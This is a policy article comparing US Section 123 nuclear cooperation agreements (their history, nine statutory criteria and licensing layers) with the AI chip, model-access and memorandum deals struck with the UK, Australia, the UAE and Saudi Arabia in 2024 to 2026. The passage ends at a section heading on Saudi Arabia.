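# Corporate AI Access Deals Compared with US Section 123 Nuclear Cooperation Agreements

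## What a Section 123 agreement is

A Section 123 agreement, or 123 agreement, sets the terms for peaceful nuclear cooperation between the United States and another government. It is named after Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the law that governs American nuclear exports. American firms may not sell a reactor, its critical parts, or its enriched uranium fuel to a foreign country unless such an agreement is in force. The recipient accepts conditions meant to keep the technology out of weapons programmes, including international inspection and an American say over what happens to the fuel after use.

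Between 2024 and 2026, American companies and the US government made many deals that give foreign governments and firms access to artificial intelligence (AI) models or the specialised chips that run them. These AI access deals have much looser terms than Section 123 nuclear agreements. Whether the AI deals should be more like the nuclear agreements depends on what the nuclear agreements contain and why people thought reactors needed conditions.

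### Why reactors and fuel come with conditions

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. About seven atoms in every thousand are uranium-235, the lighter form that splits easily and can sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, while a bomb typically needs about 90 percent. Enrichment raises that share, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges, and the same machines can enrich uranium for either use.

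Enriching natural uranium into reactor fuel takes more work than enriching that fuel to bomb grade. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven are uranium-235. An ideal plant removes 860 of the other atoms to reach 5 percent uranium-235, and only about 130 more to reach 90 percent. A country that can make its own reactor fuel has therefore already mastered most of what it would need to make bomb material.

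While fuel is in a reactor, some of its uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. Reprocessing chemically separates that plutonium, and the leftover uranium, from the rest of the used fuel. The plutonium can then be used in reactor fuel or nuclear weapons.

The law professor David Koplow, in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act (1978)*, calls such fuels, facilities and technologies "dual capable." Their double use also makes current disputes hard to settle. The agreement that American and Saudi ministers signed in July 2026 opens a path to uranium enrichment in Saudi Arabia of up to 20 percent, a level at which only 35 of the original thousand atoms remain. Saudi Arabia says it is interested only in making reactor fuel. The Arms Control Association, in *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026), objects that the same technology can make material for a bomb. Both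 statements can be true, and the machinery would not show which use a government will choose ten years later. The conditions in a 123 agreement therefore continue to apply long after delivery.

### From Atoms for Peace to the 1978 Act

The policy began on 8 December 1953, when President Dwight Eisenhower told the United Nations General Assembly in his *Atoms for Peace Speech* (1953) that the American monopoly on atomic weapons had ended and that the knowledge behind them would eventually spread, possibly to every country. He proposed that governments give uranium and fissionable material from their stockpiles to a new international agency, which would guard it and allocate it for electricity, medicine and agriculture. He saw it as an advantage that work could start before the powers agreed on a worldwide inspection system.

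In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 (*Public Law 703*), the U.S. Congress left room for an international pool, but required even cooperation with a pool to rest on an agreement under the new Section 123. The Atomic Energy Commission, then in charge of nuclear matters, had to set out the terms of cooperation and obtain three guaranties from the other side: that it would maintain the agreed safeguards, that it would not use the material for weapons or any other military purpose, and that it would not pass the material on to others except as the agreement allowed. The president then had to determine in writing that the agreement would promote the common defence and security and pose no "unreasonable risk" to it. The text went to a joint committee of Congress for thirty days. The wording of the president's determination has survived every later amendment, and Donald Trump signed one in the same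 words for the Saudi agreement in July 2026.

The trade that followed took place mostly under agreements with single countries rather than through a common bank of material. The first agreement was with Turkey. Eisenhower announced on 3 May, in his *Statement by the President on Approving a Proposed Agreement With Turkey* (1955), that the text would go to Congress. According to a White House release of the same day, the Commission would lease Turkey up to six kilograms of uranium-235. The fuel came from 100 kilograms that the president had set aside for research abroad, chiefly in small reactors. The agreement, which the State Department published as *Atomic energy cooperation for civil uses* (1955), took effect on 10 June, the day it was signed.

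An agreement with Israel followed a month later, and the United Nations Treaty Series carries its full text as *Agreement for co-operation concerning civil uses of atomic energy* (1955). It has only ten articles but already contains much of the later system. The United States leased the fuel rather than selling it. Israel could hold at most six kilograms of uranium-235 at a time, in uranium enriched to no more than 20 percent, plus an allowance for fuel that was cooling or in transit. It had to return used fuel elements unaltered, keep records of how it ran its reactors, report every year, and let American representatives inspect the leased material on request. After five years, unless the parties renewed the agreement, Israel had to return all the fuel at its own expense. Private firms in the two countries could deal with each other directly, but only within these limits and with any licences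 the two governments required.

These early terms did not cover anything the recipient had obtained elsewhere or built itself, so a government could in principle honour them and still run a separate, uninspected programme. In 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, which made Congress far less willing to rely on such terms. Congress declared in the *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978* that the spread of nuclear explosives, and of the direct capability to make them, was a "grave threat" to American security.

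The 1978 Act rewrote Section 123 with a longer list of requirements. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, a primer by Paul Kerr and Mary Beth Nikitin (2026) for the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, highlights three of the changes. Countries without nuclear weapons had to accept international safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear work before they could have an agreement. Congress gained a power to review export licences. Exports would stop if a country tested a nuclear device, violated its safeguards agreements or continued weapons-related activities.

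The Act also offered recipients something, at least on paper. Its statement of purpose, now part of Title 22 of the U.S. Code, committed the United States to act reliably in supplying reactors and fuel to countries with effective non-proliferation policies. In his *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 Statement on Signing H.R. 8638 Into Law* (1978), President Jimmy Carter promised more predictable licensing and said a new enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, would allow the country to remain a reliable supplier. He also conceded that the rules, which put new conditions on countries that had signed up under the old ones, might mean "adjustments by our friends abroad".

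### The nine criteria

The requirements now stand in the volume of the U.S. Code on *The Public Health and Welfare*, as nine numbered paragraphs of Section 123a. The guaranties on safeguards, military use and retransfer descend from the 1954 text, in stricter form. The others date from 1978. In plain words:

1. The recipient keeps safeguards, meaning accounting and inspection to check that nobody diverts material to weapons, on everything supplied and on the plutonium or enriched uranium produced with it, for as long as it holds them and even if the agreement ends.
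2. A recipient without nuclear weapons keeps the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, on all its peaceful nuclear activities, whoever supplied them.
3. The recipient uses nothing supplied, and no nuclear material produced with it, for nuclear explosives, for research on them, or for any other military purpose.
4. The United States may demand back what it supplied, and the nuclear material produced with it, if the recipient explodes a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement with the IAEA.
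5. The recipient does not transfer supplied material, facilities or classified data to unauthorised persons or out of its own control without American consent.
6. The recipient keeps the material physically secure.
7. The recipient does not enrich or reprocess supplied material, or material that has passed through a supplied reactor, without prior American approval.
8. The recipient stores plutonium and highly enriched uranium only in facilities that the United States has approved in advance.
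9. If the United States transfers sensitive nuclear technology, all of these conditions also apply to the plants and nuclear material that the recipient produces with it.

The criteria cover an unusually wide range of material and facilities. A buyer of American fuel takes on duties for the plutonium that later forms in it, and a buyer of an American reactor takes on duties for any non-American fuel it burns there. The second criterion, on comprehensive IAEA safeguards, even covers facilities with no American content. That criterion and the one on return do not apply to countries recognised as nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

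Section 123 does not require the recipient to give up enrichment and reprocessing or to accept the Additional Protocol, though people often think it requires both. A few governments have promised to give up enrichment and reprocessing, a commitment known as the gold standard. The Additional Protocol is a stronger safeguards agreement that lets IAEA inspectors look beyond declared nuclear material. The Arms Control Association points out in *The U.S. Atomic Energy Act Section 123 At a Glance* (2023) that a recipient under a standard agreement needs American permission to enrich American uranium, but can still buy enrichment technology from another supplier and use it on uranium that is not American.

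The president may exempt an agreement from any of the nine criteria after finding that the criterion would seriously harm non-proliferation objectives or endanger national security. Congress must then vote to approve the agreement, whereas other agreements can take effect without such a vote. According to Kerr and Nikitin, no agreement now in force relies on an exemption. Congress passed a separate law in 2006 for India, which has nuclear weapons and is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

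### Layers of permission

A 123 agreement sets the terms on which nuclear trade may happen, but it does not require either side to trade. Trade can also be delayed for years after an agreement is approved, as it was with China. Congress approved the first US–China agreement in 1985 but barred export licences until the president certified China's conduct on non-proliferation, and it suspended nuclear cooperation altogether after the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989. President Clinton signed the certifications in January 1998, and implementation could begin that March, more than twelve years after Congress approved the agreement.

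Each export of nuclear material or equipment also needs its own licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the independent agency that licenses American power plants, issues the licences for reactors and fuel. Besides checking that an agreement exists, the Commission tests each shipment against separate criteria on safeguards, explosive use, physical security, retransfer and reprocessing, which are close to the nine that apply to the agreement itself. The executive branch must also judge that the export would not harm the common defence and security. If the Commission finds that an export fails the criteria, the president can still authorise it by executive order, but must first put the case before Congress for sixty days of session.

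Some uses of supplies already delivered need a further approval, which US law calls a subsequent arrangement. Enriching or reprocessing supplied material requires one, and plans for storing used fuel may too. The Secretary of Energy must publish a finding that the arrangement will not harm national security, then wait at least fifteen days before it takes effect. For reprocessing, the Secretary must also report the reasons to the foreign affairs committees of both chambers of Congress. The first test came within months of the 1978 Act, when Japan asked to send used fuel to the United Kingdom for reprocessing and the United States agreed.

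Separate rules govern nuclear know-how. Part 810 of the Energy Department's regulations covers reactor designs, operating information, training and help with making fuel, and the Secretary of Energy can authorise their transfer to a country that has no 123 agreement. The Secretary must still consider whether an agreement is in force, and the list of countries to which firms may send certain kinds of assistance under a general authorisation is based mainly on the list of 123 partners. Smaller reactor components and goods with both nuclear and ordinary uses also have their own licensing channels, the latter at the Commerce Department.

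A government can tighten these upper layers without changing the agreement beneath them. Christopher Ford, in *Negotiating Nuclear Security*, recounts a case from his time at the State Department, where he ran the bureau that negotiates 123 agreements. The Obama administration concluded a new agreement with China in 2015, and American officials later learned that China was using Western reactor design software in its naval propulsion programme. In October 2018 the first Trump administration changed the export rules so that licences for many transfers would face a presumption of denial. The agreement remained in force and runs until 2045. Ford is defending his own administration's decision and criticises his predecessors' 2015 negotiation, but the case still shows how a government can change its policy through licensing.

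Ford also describes a newer and weaker instrument, the nuclear cooperation memorandum of understanding, which at least twelve countries have signed with the United States. These memoranda create no binding duties and cannot serve as the legal basis for selling a reactor. They prepare a country for a 123 agreement through advice on matters such as independent regulation.

### Present extent and main features

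Kerr and Nikitin list 26 agreements in force as of September 2026. One of them covers the 27 member states of Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, so the Department of Energy counts 50 partner countries, plus Taiwan and the IAEA, in *123 Agreements for Peaceful Cooperation*. Twenty of the 26 agreements have thirty-year terms. The other six range from fifteen years for Turkey to an indefinite term for Taiwan, and several agreements renew in five-year steps unless a party objects. The Saudi agreement would add another partner. The Trump administration sent it to Congress on 24 August 2026, and the outcome was still undecided when Brookings published *Approving the US-Saudi nuclear deal while reducing proliferation risks* that October.

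A thirty-year term is long for a trade agreement, but a reactor may run for twice that. The length of the relationship explains much of what each side has wanted from it. Six features of the bargain are worth looking for in the AI access deals.

Limits on the recipient matter most to the supplier, because a country that later decided to build a weapon would use its enrichment and reprocessing plants. These limits are also the hardest terms to obtain. Ford's bureau tried repeatedly to get Saudi Arabia to accept gold-standard terms and failed, and he adds that rival suppliers ask for less, which weakens the US negotiating position. Congress reviews the terms for 90 days of session. Its members did not negotiate them and may weigh a sale differently from the officials who want it. Safeguards warn the supplier of diversion, and they can also help an honest recipient by giving its neighbours more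 than its word to rely on.

Consent rights let the supplier approve or refuse later uses or transfers of the fuel, which keeps the United States involved after export. They also create ongoing uncertainty for a recipient with its own energy plans. Japan had to keep seeking approvals for its used fuel until it won a thirty-year advance consent in 1988. Supply assurances address the worry that the supplier will change its law after the recipient has built its grid around imported fuel. The United States changed its law in 1978, causing lasting trouble for the American-built power station at Tarapur in India. Return rights let the supplier take back what it supplied. In 1955 this meant the routine return of leased fuel at the end of a term. Under present law it is a remedy for the worst breaches, and the United States would have to press its claim against a government that had just tested a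 bomb or ended inspections.

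## The AI access deals of 2024–2026: who supplies what to whom

Section 123 agreements all start from the same nine statutory criteria, but AI access deals have no common form. Some are contracts, some are memoranda of understanding, and the public knows others mainly through press releases.

In its last weeks in office, the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which would have governed exports of AI chips and model weights to the whole world. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* recounts that in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and then concluded large chip deals during the president's tour of Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the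 administration no longer planned to replace the rule, as the law firm Morgan Lewis reports in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). Foreign access to advanced chips now depends on older export rules and on deals with particular countries and firms.

The deals fall into four kinds, according to what changes hands and who signs:

- In a company memorandum, an AI developer and a foreign government state that they intend to work together. Little or nothing changes hands under the memorandum itself.
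- In a chip or data-centre deal, American chips go to a foreign country, where a local firm, an American firm or both will run them. Companies sign the contracts, and the US government decides whether the chips may leave.
- In a government programme, Washington promotes American AI to many countries at once, or invites them to join a common declaration.
- In a restricted-model arrangement, a developer lets chosen organisations use a model that it does not offer to the public.

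The deals vary as much in legal force as in content. Microsoft and the Emirati AI company G42 describe their 2024 agreement as binding. The British and Australian governments wrote into their memoranda that the documents have no legal force. Officials signed the American partnerships with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, but most of the large numbers attached to them come from announcements and press reports. Export law binds the American seller in every case.

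### Hosted access, chips and weights

A trained AI model is a very large set of numbers, called its weights. To answer a question, a computer loads the weights into the memory of AI chips, turns the question into numbers, and puts both through a long series of multiplications that produce the answer piece by piece. Using a model therefore requires both the weights and enough chips to run them. What a supplier can still control after a deal depends on which of the two the recipient holds.

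With hosted access, the recipient holds neither. A user's request goes to the provider's servers, the model runs there, and only the answer comes back. The provider can record requests, refuse some of them, and close an account. It can also stop the service without the user's cooperation, as in the June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models.

Large numbers of AI chips are hard to hide, partly because they use so much power. Just Security estimated that the 5-gigawatt campus planned in Abu Dhabi could hold up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, or about two kilowatts per chip including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, 100,000 chips would need about 200 megawatts, roughly the output of a small power station. Whoever controls the chips can run any model whose weights they have, including their own or a Chinese one, and the chipmaker does not see the requests. The seller's government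 has most of its control before shipment. Afterwards, its main way to influence the buyer is to block the next shipment, which matters because chipmakers release faster chips every year or two and a customer that gets no new ones falls behind.

A model's weights are a computer file. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A copy works as well as the original and costs almost nothing to make. Anyone who has one can use the model unobserved and train it further to remove its refusals. They still need chips, but far fewer than the developer used to create the model. The developer cannot take the weights back, because it cannot check that the holder has deleted every copy. Some developers publish their weights. Others, including OpenAI and Anthropic with their strongest models, keep them closed, and none of the deals described here includes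 a public promise to give a government the weights of a closed frontier model.

The location of the equipment complicates this. Chips can run a model only with its weights in their memory, so a company that serves a model from a data centre in Abu Dhabi has to bring the weights there. Its customers still have only hosted access, but the chips and weights are now on another government's territory. Just Security raises the possibility that Gulf states might one day try to seize the chips if AI became important enough to them. The owner of the equipment, its operator and the government of the place where it sits can therefore be three different parties, and in the Gulf deals they often are.

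### Company memoranda with governments

Peter Kyle, then the UK technology secretary, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed a short memorandum on 13 February 2025. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides would explore how AI tools could help citizens find government information and services. They would also continue joint research with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, and look for opportunities in science, start-ups and the AI supply chain. Anthropic offered data from its Economic Index, which tracks how people use its models at work.

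OpenAI followed in July 2025 with a broader document, the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025). It covers possible uses of AI in justice, defence and security, and education technology. OpenAI also agreed to help identify ways to build the infrastructure the government wants, and it might take part in AI Growth Zones, where the government plans to make permits and electricity easier to get. The parties use "may include" for most of the concrete possibilities, including a new programme for sharing technical information with the AI Security Institute.

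Neither memorandum specifies a price, a quantity, a delivery date or a model. Both end with a statement that they are voluntary and not legally binding, and that they do not prejudge later purchasing decisions. Britain promised neither company preference and signed with both within six months. Each company gains a working relationship with a large potential customer, and the government learns early what the models can do.

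Access comes through the contracts that may follow a memorandum. Anthropic later announced that the British technology department had chosen it to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website. The assistant would first help people look for work, find training and understand what support they can get. Anthropic presents the project as building on the memorandum, but the department had to select the company separately. In this respect the AI memoranda resemble the nuclear cooperation memoranda that can precede a 123 agreement. But a country that moves from a nuclear memorandum to a 123 agreement must accept the statutory conditions, while a government that moves on from an AI memorandum negotiates an ordinary service contract.

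Australia signed a memorandum with Anthropic on 1 April 2026. The published text (Australian Government, 2026) covers many of the same subjects, including exchanges with Australia's own AI Safety Institute and the use of Economic Index data on mining, farming, health care and finance. It is firmer in one respect, Anthropic's statement that it will align its Australian operations with the government's published expectations for data centres. But the closing clauses specify that the parties do not intend the memorandum to have legal effect, and they rule out preferential treatment for Anthropic in procurement, grants or regulation.

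OpenAI went further in Abu Dhabi in the autumn of 2026. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports a series of agreements with the emirate's government, sovereign investment institutions and energy companies, covering investment as well as the use of AI in public services. Regional funds were reportedly also discussing joining an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. If they join, institutions tied to a recipient will also finance the supplier, giving both sides more to lose than they would have under a British memorandum.

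### Microsoft and G42

The first large Gulf deal was a contract between two companies, Microsoft and G42. On 15 April 2024, Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake and that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board (Microsoft 2024). G42 would move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and the two companies would sell AI services across the Middle East, Central Asia and Africa. They also agreed to support a $1 billion fund for developers.

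Microsoft and G42 backed the investment with a binding "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement", though no government is a party to it. They drafted it in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments, and Microsoft also says it took suggestions from Democrats and Republicans in Congress. The agreement commits the companies to meet or exceed American standards on cybersecurity and physical security, export controls, data protection, responsible AI and checks on customers. Microsoft's two public accounts don't set out the agreement's clauses or the remedies for a breach.

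*The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* (Lim, 2024) reports that the Biden administration valued Microsoft's investment in G42 for pushing out Huawei, the Chinese technology company. A private investment had produced a result that a government might otherwise have sought by treaty. Microsoft also gained G42 as a committed customer of its cloud.

The chips that came with the partnership went mostly to Microsoft. In November 2025 Microsoft put its total UAE spending from 2023 to 2029 at $15.2 billion, including more than $10 billion for data centres and related infrastructure. It had built up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips there under licences from the Biden administration, and the Trump administration approved the equivalent of 60,400 more in September 2025. Those had not shipped when Smith spoke to reporters that November, but he expected them to within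 months, according to The Standard's *Microsoft to invest over US15bln in UAE*.

The 60,400 figure is in equivalents of the A100, a chip from 2020, while the new licences are for Nvidia's GB300, which is several times as powerful. The licences therefore cover far fewer than 60,400 actual chips, and the figure cannot be compared directly with the GB300 counts in the later deals.

Microsoft uses these chips to provide its own models and those of OpenAI, Anthropic and open-source developers. An Emirati ministry that uses one of the closed models has hosted access, although the machine running it may be only a few miles away. Just Security notes that Anthropic supported the Biden diffusion rule and called for keeping chips in democratic countries. Its models are nonetheless available in the UAE through Microsoft's data centres, which shows that a model can reach a country without a deal between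 its developer and the host government.

### The US–UAE partnership

The next arrangement was larger, and this time governments led it. On 15 May 2025 President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, attended the unveiling of a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. According to the US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build the campus and American companies would operate its data centres. The computing was reserved for large American cloud companies (hyperscalers) and other approved cloud providers, which could serve customers across a region containing nearly half the world's population.

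The legal basis is a framework called the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. The UAE foreign ministry, in *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025), says it rests on "a set of joint commitments". The United States would make deeper technology cooperation easier, and the campus would meet American security standards. In return, the UAE promised to invest in American data centres and break with China in AI. Both governments present it as a framework for cooperation and have not called it a treaty. Soon after the announcement, Just Security listed what was still unknown, including how much say Washington would keep over the use of the chips, who could access the data centres remotely, and what penalties would follow a violation.

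Press reports summarised by Just Security said that the UAE could buy the equivalent of 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies on the campus. This is the most quoted number, but it did not appear in the Commerce release. The Commerce Department first approved sales to G42 on 19 November 2025. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised the company to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, about a third of its reported share for a single year. The approval depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", in the department's words as quoted in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025).

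The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* reports that Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba confirmed a first delivery of advanced Nvidia chips in May 2026, without saying how many. The embassy calls the partnership a "gold standard" for AI cooperation and cites the UAE's 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States as part of its record of trustworthiness. The term "gold standard" originally referred to that nuclear agreement and had a precise meaning there, which it lacks in the embassy's description of AI cooperation.

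The UAE's legal position changed on 10 July 2026, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule in the Federal Register. Most buyers in the UAE still need a licence for advanced AI chips. Listed users do not, as long as everyone who will receive or use the chips is also on the list. The list has three parts:

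- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts first. To keep it after that date, they must either "become U.S. companies" or apply for new approval. Morgan Lewis points out that BIS did not say what becoming a U.S. company would involve. It could mean anything from moving a headquarters to selling a majority of the shares, and the Emirati state would give up very different things in each case. BIS also promised a favourable review of licence applications involving MGX, an Emirati investment company.

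The rule is binding American law, but it only determines when exporters need a licence. Anything the UAE owes in exchange comes from the 2025 framework, and BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) records only that the UAE has reaffirmed its investment commitments. The Commerce Department made the change alone and could reverse it alone. For listed users, the rule also ended the numerical cap on purchases that came with individual approvals, so the 35,000 figure is no longer the limit on what G42 may import.

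War has since complicated construction of the campus. Fighting between Iran and the United States and Israel began in February 2026, and in March Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In September Reuters reported, citing six unnamed people, that the Emirati authorities were revising the campus plan (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Four of the six expected a network of sites across the country to replace the single campus, and officials were reportedly considering underground halls and air defences. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned.

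The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. It was expected to go ahead with some extra protection. Reuters put the capacity due in 2026 at 200 megawatts, while the embassy put it at 500, a tenth of the 5 gigawatts unveiled in 2025.

### The US–Saudi partnership and Humain

Saudi Arabia's deals run through Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Humain's first order, during Trump's visit in May 2025, was for 18,000 Nvidia chips, out of a planned total of about one gigawatt of computing. The formal agreement came in November, when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Saudi Foreign Minister Prince Faisal bin Farhan signed the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership on 19 November, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia and US sign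 'Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership'*.

The US strategic partnership on AI with Saudi Arabia covers the supply of advanced semiconductors, AI applications, infrastructure, the building of national capabilities, and investment, according to a State Department statement reproduced in MLex's *US signs strategic partnership on AI with Saudi Arabia* (2025). The House Republican Policy Committee calls the document a memorandum of understanding that gives the kingdom access to American AI systems. Neither description includes a number of chips. The Commerce Department provided one the same day, when it gave Humain a ceiling equivalent to 35,000 GB300s, the same as G42's and with the same kind of conditions.

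According to Particle.news' *U.S. Clears Nvidia AI Chip Exports to Saudi Humain and UAE's G42*, a news aggregator's summary, Humain planned to deploy about 600,000 Nvidia chips, some seventeen times what the department had approved. Al Majalla's *The full list of Saudi–US deals clinched in Washington* includes a Humain data-centre project with AMD and Cisco that would grow from 100 megawatts to a gigawatt, a 500-megawatt project with Nvidia, and a 2-gigawatt cluster with the American start-up Luma AI. It also includes a partnership with Elon Musk's company xAI, which is the first customer for a 500-megawatt site, according to Particle.news.

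A year later, only a small part of the planned capacity was finished. AMD, Cisco and Humain announced around the start of September 2026 that AMD's MI355X chips were running in Saudi Arabia and serving customers. They planned to add up to 250 megawatts from 2027 (Evertiq, *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia*, 2026). In October Humain announced an expansion with Nvidia of up to 84 megawatts, of which 50 would serve an unnamed American customer (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026). The expansion amounts to about 27,000 chips, with the first installations planned for the last quarter of 2026 and newer Nvidia systems for 2027 (EconoTimes, *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA*, 2026). In November Humain signed $667 million of financing with the Saudi infrastructure fund Infra (Arab News, *Humain,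 Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*, 2026).

The chip numbers reported for these deals count different things. An announced number is usually the total the parties hope will be delivered over several years, while a licensed number is the most the buyer may receive. Actual delivery figures are the hardest to find because neither buyers nor sellers have to publish them.

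| Where the chips go | Announced or reported | Approved by the US government | Delivered or running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's data centres in the UAE | No separate total | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s by 2025, and 60,400 more in September 2025 | The first 21,500; the later chips had not shipped by November 2025 |
| G42 and the Abu Dhabi campus | 500,000 chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 | Up to 35,000 GB300-equivalents for G42 in November 2025; no licence needed for listed users since July 2026 | First batch by May 2026, number not given |
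| Humain in Saudi Arabia | About 600,000 Nvidia chips, plus AMD systems | Up to 35,000 GB300-equivalents in November 2025 | AMD systems running by September 2026; first chips of the 84-megawatt Nvidia expansion planned for late 2026 |

American companies sell the chips for the Gulf deals and are also to use much of the computing. Part of it will be on an Abu Dhabi campus reserved for approved cloud providers, and an American company is the largest customer in Humain's latest expansion. The Gulf firms supply land, electricity and capital, and earn rent. A country that buys an American reactor normally uses the electricity itself, so "recipient" fits these deals less well than it fits nuclear trade. How much capability the host country gains depends on the share of the chips it can use itself. For the Abu Dhabi campus as a whole, the only public indication of that share is the reported allocation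 of a fifth to G42.

### Government programmes

The Gulf partnerships were negotiated individually, but on 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which set up the American AI Exports Program to sell American AI more widely. The programme supports "full-stack" packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models, security and applications, so that a foreign buyer can get a working system from one group of American suppliers. Companies form the groups and propose the packages, and the government can back those it selects with diplomacy and finance. The order directs American agencies but does not bind foreign governments. According to Morgan Lewis, the packages must still comply with export controls, so a place in the programme does not replace a licence.

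The same aim appears in agreements between governments. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* with the United Kingdom, a technology agreement that also covers nuclear energy, includes promoting American and British exports of chips, data centres and models. It is separate from the two documents Britain signed with OpenAI and Anthropic. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, considers the Gulf partnerships among the most concrete results so far of the administration's international AI strategy and possible prototypes for deals elsewhere. It warns, however, that without formal oversight they could spread technology that is American only in name and does not serve American interests. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in discussing the July 2026 rule, also expects the UAE's list of approved users to be the template for other partners.

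Pax Silica is a State Department initiative on economic security that covers computing, AI and the critical minerals used in the hardware. Countries join by signing a declaration, which does not entitle them to a set number of chips. The UAE signed on 14 January 2026, and its embassy lists Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Australia, Singapore, Israel and the Netherlands as fellow participants. The UAE gained easier access to chips six months later, but BIS based that decision on the country's defence partnership with the United States, its military support and the 2025 framework, and did not cite Pax Silica. Membership may help a country's reputation in Washington, but the UAE's case gives no evidence that it is enough to secure chips.

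### Restricted models for chosen organisations

The last kind of deal covers the strongest models and has the least public documentation. A developer may judge a new model too dangerous for general release, for example because it is very good at finding security flaws in software, but still want defenders to have it before attackers get something similar. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, announced in April 2026, is an example. It gives selected organisations, including some outside the United States, access to a restricted model so that they can find and fix weaknesses in important software.

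The provider hosts the model and keeps control of the weights. This differs from an ordinary subscription in that the developer chooses who may join. A foreign bank or ministry that wants to take part applies to a company, on the company's terms, and no list in the Federal Register sets out who qualifies. Of the four kinds, this one gives the supplier the tightest control, because it can monitor use and end access at any time. An excluded government has little recourse, though, and may find that a private firm abroad has decided whether its hospitals and power grids get the same early warning as its neighbours'.

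## What the recipient promises not to do

US law requires a country without nuclear weapons to promise in a 123 agreement that it will use what it receives only for peaceful purposes and accept inspection of all its nuclear activities. A promise to give up enrichment and reprocessing is optional.

### Peaceful use, inspection and renunciation

The 2009 agreement with the UAE contains all three promises, each in its own article (U.S. House of Representatives, *Agreement for Cooperation*, 2009).

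Article 9, on peaceful use, bars the UAE from using American material, equipment or components, or any material produced with them, for a nuclear explosive, for research on one, or "for any military purpose". The one exception is electricity that reaches a military base through a power network. Without it, the UAE could have broken the agreement as soon as an air base drew power from a grid with an American-supplied reactor on it. The promise applies only to the supplied goods and what comes from them, so it would not cover a reactor with no American parts that runs on fuel from elsewhere.

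"Any military purpose" covers more than weapons, and includes powering a military submarine. In the autumn of 2025 President Trump approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered attack submarines. Kelsey Davenport (2025), in *U.S. Supports South Korean Enrichment, Reprocessing*, points out that South Korea's 123 agreement rules out using any nuclear material supplied or produced under it for this purpose. In later talks a South Korean official accepted that the submarines would need a separate agreement under American law, according to The Standard's *US South Korea discuss nuclear cooperation in security talks*.

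Article 10, on inspection, has a much wider scope. It requires the UAE to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear activities within its territory, under its jurisdiction or "carried out under its control anywhere".

Under Article 7, the UAE "shall not possess sensitive nuclear facilities within its territory". The agreement defines these as plants designed or used primarily for enrichment, for reprocessing, for making heavy water, or for making fuel that contains plutonium. The UAE also must not engage in activities "for, or relating to" enrichment or reprocessing in its territory.

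The ordinary consent right leaves a recipient free to enrich non-American uranium in a plant bought elsewhere. Article 7 closes this gap by banning the enrichment plant itself, whoever supplies the parts.

The UAE gave up enrichment and reprocessing only within its own territory. It can still buy fuel enriched abroad, and it has advance American approval to send used fuel to France or the United Kingdom for reprocessing.

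### From the UAE to Saudi Arabia

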